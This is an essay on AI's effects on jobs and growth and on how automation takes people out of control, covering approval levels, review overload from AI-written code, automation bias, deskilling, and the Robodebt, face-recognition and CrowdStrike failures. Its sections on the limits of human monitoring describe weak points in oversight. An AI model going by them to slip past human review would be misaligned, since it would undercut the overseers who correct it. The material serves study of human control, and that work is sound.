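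Young people suffer most when companies stop hiring, whatever the reason. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the number of US jobs and the labour force had both hardly grown over the previous year. AI may have made weak hiring worse for graduates without being the main cause. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, gives a similar account and describes the effect on total employment as small. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the economist Jed Kolko says that most studies find no meaningful difference between workers more and less affected by AI.

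ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) estimates that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to only 12,700 layoffs. But this comparison leaves out people whom companies never hired, and ITIF wrote in a 2017 paper that companies often shrink by not replacing staff who leave. The timing also makes AI look better for jobs, since companies have to build data centres before the software in them can replace anyone. In November 2026, ITIF itself called for better federal statistics because policymakers lacked the data to understand AI's effect on work.

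### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named in a 2021 paper, may explain why AI's benefits are hard to see in economic statistics. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain staff, redesign processes and prepare data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but often not what it produces, so measured productivity falls at first.

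Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a month and make 1,000 units. For two years, the firm diverts a tenth of those hours to reorganisation. Afterwards, the same staff make 1,150 units a month.

| Year | Hours on production | Hours on reorganisation | Units per month | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
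| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,150 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity drops by 10%, then jumps by 28% between years 2 and 3. Both changes are misleading. In the first two years, the staff work as hard as before, but part of their work goes into organising the company better. In year 3, they benefit from that earlier work as well as from the technology. The firm needs 16 months of higher output to make up for the units it lost.

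For the whole economy, the dip depends on how much firms are investing in reorganisation at the time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if statisticians had counted such investment in computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure. (They used total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together.)

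The theory is hard to test with national data, because a dip before a take-off looks the same as a technology that does not work. Data from individual companies are more useful. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, studied US manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found short-term losses in productivity and profit after companies adopted AI. The estimated fall in productivity was 1.33 percentage points in a simple comparison, and as much as 60 points after adjusting for the kinds of company that choose to adopt AI. The 60-point estimate is large enough to deserve some caution.

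Older businesses suffered most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning established management practices, such as monitoring production targets. Among companies that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, as the J-curve predicts. That comparison leaves out companies that failed, so it probably overstates what an average adopter can expect. The study also covers mostly older industrial AI rather than today's language models and agents.

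### Forecasts for AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary enormously, even when economists use the same formula. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving:

productivity gain = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 4.6% comes from estimates that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and would be profitable to use for a little under a quarter of those. The resulting gain is 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach in 2024 with different input estimates, and their middle result was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

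Acemoglu's figures relied on early experiments with chatbots and similar tools. AI agents can now handle much longer tasks, so his estimate that AI would affect 4.6% of activity looks too low. If AI affected 15% of activity and cut the cost of that activity by 30%, productivity would rise 4.5% over ten years. That is nearly seven times the gain he estimated, but far too little to double productivity growth.

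Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023, estimating that widespread use of AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. This matches Atkinson's hope of 3%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, thought it plausible in 2023 that AI able to replace most human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as today, but they did not think anyone could be highly confident of it. By contrast, the CBO's 1.5% is below the recent US average, and Baker notes that virtually no major forecaster expects a boom large enough to cause mass unemployment.

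Studies of particular jobs show that AI can raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and helped inexperienced agents most. But the AI advised people rather than replacing them. A faster help desk also adds little to national output unless similar gains spread to many other jobs.

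### Safer roads

Income per head misses some of the most important benefits of automation. When a driverless car avoids a crash, it prevents injury and grief, but also spending on repairs, hospital treatment and lawyers, which counts towards economic output. Safer roads can therefore make people better off while reducing measured income.

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best data. Kusano and colleagues (2025), many of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Swiss Re insurance data, which Waymo helped to analyse, also showed far fewer claims.

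The taxis operated in a few American cities, so these results do not show how safe driverless cars would be in heavy snow or on country roads. The taxis also drove too few miles to compare deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the same distance.

Still, this is strong evidence that autonomy itself can be valuable. A driverless car doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at its phone, so part of the gain comes from removing the person. If driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on US roads, the benefit would be worth about $260 billion a year at the US government's usual value of around $13 million per life saved. That is a little under 1% of US economic output, before counting injuries avoided. Professional drivers might lose their livelihoods, which neither the crash statistics nor this calculation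 takes into account.

### If owners no longer need workers

Atkinson's argument assumes that people will always have something to sell that others want to buy. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could make this untrue. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior office staff, then replace more senior employees as AI improves. Eventually, companies and governments would earn most of their income from AI rather than from people's work, and so lose their reason to invest in people's education, health or prosperity.

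They compare this to the "resource curse". A government that depends on taxing wages needs educated and productive citizens, but one funded by oil revenue can neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do.

Carvalho, an Oxford economist, makes a similar argument but presents the outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but disastrous. He points out that owners have always needed workers, and that states have depended on their populations for production and military strength. If AI and robots removed that dependence, powerful people might see no reason to keep public education or support a universal basic income. The usual answer to lost wages, taxing the winners and paying everyone else, would then need the support of people who no longer had much to gain from it.

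Wages could fall even as the economy grew. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year. Employers would then have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, unless the person offered something extra. They also cite Matthew Barnett, who notes that people, unlike AI systems, need a minimum income to live on. If AI kept getting cheaper, it could push wages below that minimum.

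Critics most often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They argue that AI systems would concentrate on their most valuable work and leave the rest to people. This may well keep people employed, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. Carvalho adds that people might invest less in their skills if they expected to compete with machines, which would weaken their position further.

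Atkinson replies that this kind of AI is not coming soon, if ever. He lists work he thinks AI cannot do, including the jobs of police officers, plumbers and flight attendants, and says that most of the economy involves people, physical things or very complex ideas. His case is strongest for physical work, and Drago and Laine agree that robots are further behind. It is weaker for office work. In 2023 he included consulting among the jobs AI could not do, but conceded that language models might affect some routine knowledge jobs more than earlier automation had.

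Drago and Laine cite economic modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over every task. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, some tasks remain beyond automation, and wages fall at first and then recover. In these models, long-run wages depend less on how many jobs AI takes over than on whether people keep some tasks that the rest of the economy needs.

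The resource curse isn't inevitable either. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests countries would do best to decide who owns AI and how to tax it while workers still have economic power. Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely, developing tools that help people rather than replace them, and strengthening democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks competition policy is especially important, because a few companies could otherwise control much of the world's cognitive work.

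Current data do not show that this process is under way. Labour's share of US business output is at a record low, and wages and benefits have fallen to just below half of national income, but labour's share began to fall long before modern AI. The gap in young people's employment is consistent with both Drago and Laine's first stage and an ordinary hiring slowdown.

### The conditions behind "simply"

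Atkinson wrote in 2006 that automation would "help" to raise living standards, which is easier to defend than the claim that autonomy raises them on its own. His later work adds conditions. He expects new jobs to keep up with automation, especially if macroeconomic policy is "calibrated appropriately", meaning that governments and central banks keep total spending high enough. He also wants much better support for displaced workers. He told the Senate forum that in 2015 the United States ranked 33rd out of 34 countries for spending on programmes that help people into work, relative to the size of its economy.

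Such support matters more as the curve gets steeper. If machines displace 1% of workers a year and each takes six months to find a new job, about 0.5% of the workforce is unemployed for this reason at any time. If machines displace 6% a year and the search takes two years because more people are competing for the same jobs, about 12% is unemployed. Atkinson's claim that a steeper curve is always better therefore holds only while workers can adapt as quickly as technology displaces them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends trials of wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

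ITIF's *The Enterprise Automation Imperative* (2019) accepts that governments can do much to reduce inequality, but argues that these efforts will probably fall short without higher productivity. That is a reason to want growth, but growth does not ensure that the gains are shared.

Freedom from drudgery also requires choosing to work less. Baker notes that people in Germany, France and other wealthy countries work 20–25% fewer hours a year than Americans. After 20 years of 3% growth, Americans could cut their hours by 20% and still produce 44% more per head than now, assuming the same share of people had jobs. At 1.5% growth, they would produce only 8% more after the same cut. Employers are unlikely to offer shorter hours on their own, and Baker points out that the United States adopted the 40-hour week by making overtime more expensive.

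Atkinson's examples of successful automation include lifts and nail guns, which don't choose their own goals or methods. An autonomous system raises living standards only if the time it saves is worth more than the cost of supervising it and correcting its mistakes. Checking everything it does removes much of that benefit, but leaving it unchecked can be worse if its mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse.

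## How does automation take people out of control?

People can lose control of an automated system even when someone is formally in charge of it. The system may act too quickly for that person to step in, or make more decisions than anyone can check. People may also trust it too much, lose the skills to do its work themselves, or fail to foresee how it will interact with other systems. Experiments suggest that more automation usually improves performance when everything works, but makes it harder for people to take over when something fails.

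### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their examples is keeping an office within 2°C of 20°C. The manager of such a building would need:

- a goal, which the manager can change when circumstances do
- accurate information about the temperature
- enough time to decide and act before the office gets too cold
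- a means of acting, such as a heater that can replace the heat the building loses.

If sensing, deciding or intervening is missing, the other two may be useless. A powerful heater won't warm a freezing office if the thermometer is stuck at 20°C. Chin and colleagues describe the three as a loop that has to keep running because conditions keep changing. They also draw on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety", by which a system needs enough capacity, in both speed and strength, to counteract whatever disturbs it.

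A thermostat can run the whole heating loop, and the manager stays in control by noticing when it fails and being able to override it. Chin and colleagues therefore say that control is a matter of degree and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Control can also differ from person to person. Office workers who cannot reach the thermostat lack a power that their manager has, much like Leigh Estabrook's airline agent in the 2006 survey.

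Human input is a decision, approval or correction that can change what a system does. People lose control when they can no longer notice, stop or correct what a system does without unacceptable expense or harm. A thermostat may run for months without human input and still be under human control. But people who give no input for a long time may also lose the information, time or ability they would need to step in.

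### Approval, veto and notice

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that the levels differ in whether the person or the computer gets the options, selects one, approves it, starts it and tells the other about it. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 10 the computer does, and it also decides whether to tell anyone. Three levels in between show how human input shrinks:

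| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Selects an action and waits | Approve or refuse it | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in advance | Veto it in time | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Correct the results | The action has already happened |

If a bank's payment system works at level 5, a distracted employee delays a payment. At level 6, the same distraction lets a mistaken payment through. At level 7, the system sends the payment before the employee hears about it.

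The scale describes how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. If employees have ten seconds to veto a payment but need a minute to understand it, a level 6 system effectively operates at level 7. A level 5 system also works much like level 7 if an employee approves every payment without reading it.

### Speed

Suppose a trading program places 50 orders a second, and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a fault and press the stop button. By then the program has placed another 1,000 orders. The button limits the damage but cannot prevent it, so its value depends on how easily people can reverse what the program has already done. If a program had misfiled 1,000 emails, restoring them would only be a nuisance, but this many mistaken orders could bankrupt the firm.

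The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting those decisions, which is why Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task".

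Her advice depended on how quickly a process can go wrong. If operators can safely leave a fault for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut the process down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

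Designers can also make a computer decide at a pace and by methods that an operator can follow. But this gives up some of the speed and efficiency that made automation attractive, so competing companies have a reason not to do it.

### Volume

Even when every action waits for approval, there may be too many for a reviewer to check. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day. If the system proposes 10,000 actions a day, the reviewer can check 9.6% of them. Checking them all would take 11 reviewers, or one reviewer who spent less than three seconds on each.

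Reviewers could instead check a random sample, which works well for common faults. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, a sample of 960 will contain about ten of them. If only one is harmful, reviewers have a 9.6% chance of seeing it. Sampling can therefore show how well a system works overall, but reviewers cannot rely on it to stop a rare, serious mistake.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes that each engineer completed with the help of AI. Colleagues can review a change before it is merged into the company's main code. The study covers 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

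Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-authored. Total changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
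| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the increase in unreviewed code changes because the total grew so much. For every 100 code changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with written human comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work but still fell behind.

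He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly. They describe the share of changes that merged as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. These results could mean that automated reviewers do the job well enough, but there could also be faults that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, whose unlimited budgets for AI tools make it an unusually favourable case.

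AI-written changes were no less likely to receive human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Human review had therefore declined across the company's code as a whole, not just for changes written by AI.

Studies of open-source software differ on how often code changes go unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with no ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost no changes without review, whether a person or an agent had written them. It weighted every project equally so that a few huge ones could not dominate the result.

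Projects that merge some changes without review seem to consider the risk. In these projects, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. That is a sensible use of scarce attention if somebody has judged the risks correctly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a few very productive contributors whose changes get less review. Human comments per line of code also declined.

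### Misplaced trust

People have good reason to stop checking reliable automation. Kaber and Endsley call the resulting over-trust "complacency", which usually occurs with highly reliable systems and makes operators slow to detect failures.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

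Misplaced trust in a machine is hard to avoid because deferring to it is often reasonable. Suppose a system makes a yes-or-no decision correctly 99.9% of the time, a reviewer is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 5.1% of cases, and the reviewer will be right in only about one in 54 of those. A reviewer who always defers will therefore usually be correct, but will never catch the system's errors, which is what the company employs reviewers to do.

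In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A person made the final decision on every scan, but wrong suggestions changed many of those decisions. Experience gave some protection, so automation's long-term effect on people's skills also matters.

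### Lost skill

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include the rare, difficult cases, which the operator must now handle without the practice that easy cases used to provide.

Taking over from an automated system requires a feel for the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may perform like a beginner. If the process then swings, the operator has to work out whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy, in a situation that calls for more skill than usual.

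Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault also requires knowledge, which people recall more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice. She warned that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would have no chance to learn. A company might not notice this loss until those operators retired.

Finally, operators need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

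Some evidence from medicine suggests that performance can decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The paper compares 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

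This was an observational study, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when they expected no help. Either would be a problem for a hospital that relied on them to work without AI when the system failed.

### Interactions nobody designed

People can also lose control of a group of systems even when each one works as its designers intended. Suppose an office has a heater set to keep it at 21°C or above and an air conditioner set to keep it at 19°C or below. At 20°C both run constantly and work against each other. To prevent this, Chin and colleagues call for aligning the goals of the parts with the goal of the whole and with each other.

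Under distributed control, where no controller directs the whole system, it may be nobody's job to check the second kind. For example, two online sellers might list the same rare book. One seller's software always sets its price 27% above the rival's, and the other's always undercuts its rival by 0.2%. Each rule makes some commercial sense, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 every round, so a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 39 rounds. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon pushed a biology textbook above $23 million in much this way. Either seller could stop the spiral at once, but would first have to notice it.

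Testing each controller separately will not reveal such problems, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, not counting larger groups. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable.

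Automatic control can also hide a gradual failure by compensating for it so well that operators see no trend until it is too late. In one case, an autopilot masked a Boeing 747's failing engine until the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor the equipment they control for unusual movements.

### Taking over after a failure

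Researchers have directly tested how well people take over from automation. They often call the difficulty of taking over "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", which *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* defines as a loss of manual skills and situation awareness. Situation awareness is people's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

An early experiment, published in 1995, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applied human experts' rules. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. They probably lost it because they had been passively receiving the system's decisions instead of working out their own.

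Kaber and Endsley tested their own scale, which resembles Sheridan and Verplank's but assigns monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out separately. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, where there were more boxes than anyone could handle. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. Two simulated a failure by returning control to the student for a minute at three unpredictable moments. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the researchers asked the student what was happening.

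Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer carried out actions but left the strategy to them. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate strategies. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that help with carrying out actions was useful only in normal operation. People who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well after a failure.

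A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to see whether this trade-off was general. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and from worst to best performance. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
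|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance in normal operation and worsen it after a failure. This trade-off appeared strongest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In those experiments, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only two experiments.

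The pattern is more convincing than any individual number, but it comes mostly from students doing short, simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in reasonably complex work. Professionals might cope better because of their training, or worse because real failures are rarer and more confusing. If the laboratory results don't transfer to real work, the evidence for keeping people partly involved is weaker too.

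### The case for less human input

Someone who favours autonomous systems could accept the results of all these experiments and still want people to do less. A person taking over badly once a year may matter little if automation prevents hundreds of ordinary mistakes, as the crash figures for driverless taxis suggest.

In a hypothetical plant, manual operation leads to 100 dangerous faults a year, and operators correct 90% of them, leaving ten accidents. Automation reduces the faults to ten, but the operators, now out of practice, correct only half. That leaves five accidents, so the plant is safer even though its operators have become much worse at correcting faults. If automation had reduced the faults only to 30, there would have been 15 accidents. The share of faults that operators fail to correct rises fivefold, so automation has to cut the number of faults by more than a factor of five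 to make the plant safer, and by even more if the remaining accidents are more severe.

The experiments support the first half of this argument, that automation often does better in normal operation. Human checking can even make results worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. But average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, catastrophic mistakes, which are the main reason for keeping a person involved. It also doesn't measure whether people could still run the system without AI.

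Good design can keep operators informed while machines do most of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) supports this. In its partly automated condition, a computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The 1995 navigation experiment also supports this, because the amount of control people kept affected how much awareness they lost.

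The meta-analysis only partly supports using a middle level of automation. It found no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so a middle level is not automatically the best. It did suggest keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. That reduces performance somewhat in normal operation, and it works only if people can manage the workload. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

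Bainbridge suggested that a plant could shut down automatically when something goes wrong, if shutting it down is cheap and simple. In other plants, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. These measures cost money that automation was supposed to save, and she thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

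## Did surveillance, security and tracking systems slip out of human control?

The 2006 prediction was that people would disappear from activities including surveillance, security and tracking by 2020. Organisations removed human checks from parts of these systems, sometimes with terrible results, but kept the power to switch the systems off. In most of the failures below, somebody recognised the danger in advance but lacked the authority or incentive to act. Trading, electricity and cloud computing systems have failed in similar ways, often faster than anyone could react.

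Four questions help to compare these cases with the prediction:

- Had people stopped giving human input?
- Could anyone stop the system?
- Did anyone recognise the danger beforehand?
- Did anyone reverse the harm?

### Surveillance by records: Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt monitored welfare recipients through records rather than cameras. It compared the incomes they had reported with their tax records and demanded money back where the two disagreed.

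Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the scheme used annual totals. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme divided each person's total by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

The method works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The student's annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Jim Archuleta, a manager at the network equipment company Ciena, warned Pew Research Center in 2006 that rule-based automation would miss "outliers" and "exceptions",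 sometimes with life-threatening results.

The scheme began in early 2015 as a pilot called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, according to Services Australia, and later became the Online Compliance Intervention. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the public inquiry, which found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that later phase. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. Spending even one hour checking each notice would have taken about 500 full-time staff.

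Robodebt's technology was crude. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry, which described a set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions. The system involved no intelligent agent, which fits the view of the 2006 respondent who expected governments to give surveillance work to stupid agents.

The government could have stopped the scheme at any time, but the people who received the notices could not, even though many of them won their cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, but these settled only individual cases and the scheme continued. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government faced heavy public criticism by the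 end of 2016 but did not stop until November 2019.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services told officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that one was a senior official who intentionally misled another department while preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many others recognised the system's flaws but did not challenge its results.

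Sources differ on how many people the scheme affected. Information Age says that 526,000 received debt notices, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives a figure of more than 440,000. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion, but it cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts and agreed to pay almost A$600 million in compensation.

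Much of the financial harm could therefore be reversed, but only slowly. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the Federal Court approved the latest A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and that people who chose an individual assessment should not expect payment before mid-2028. That is more than eight years after the scheme stopped. Other harm was permanent, as TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

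### Surveillance by camera: face-recognition arrests

Police face recognition is closer to what most respondents in 2006 probably imagined. The software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a database and lists the faces that look most similar. Suppose the database holds 10 million photographs and each comparison with the wrong person has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a match. The search will produce ten false matches on average, even if the culprit is not in the database.

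A detective then has to decide whether any of these people committed the crime. This is hard because the software has selected people who look like the suspect, so a witness who recognises one of them in a set of photographs may only be confirming the resemblance.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched an image from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Michigan State Police, which ran the search, had labelled the match an investigative lead that did not justify an arrest.

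People were involved at every stage of this case. A detective, a witness and a magistrate could each have stopped the arrest, but each relied on an earlier step that rested on the match. The problem was deference, which also misled the radiologists who received false suggestions.

Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 after a false face-recognition match. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States following such matches. The true number could be higher, because defendants do not always learn that police used the software.

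The danger of false matches was well known by the time of Williams's arrest. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many facial recognition algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. San Francisco had banned police use of the technology in May 2019, so a city could decide to do without it.

In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. This restores a human check more effectively than telling detectives to be careful, because they now need separate evidence.

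### Security: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. Because attackers keep changing their methods, the company sends new detection rules several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

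CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, and the program that applied the rules, which received only 20. The fault stayed hidden for months because the rules used in testing and the first ones sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never needed to read it.

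One of the rules in the July update required a specific value in the 21st field. That value did not exist, so when the program tried to read it, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had already passed the rule because the validator was also built on the assumption that there were 21 inputs.

People still wrote the rules, but nobody tested the new one in the program that would run it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as saying it released the update partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and earlier successes. The company also sent the update to its customers without trying it on a small group first. Customers had no say over when these rules reached their machines.

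CrowdStrike was able to withdraw the faulty update after 78 minutes (04:09 to 05:27 UTC), according to its *Technical Details* (2024), but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* explains that someone had to start each one in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand unless their organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million computers would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand people working for a year.

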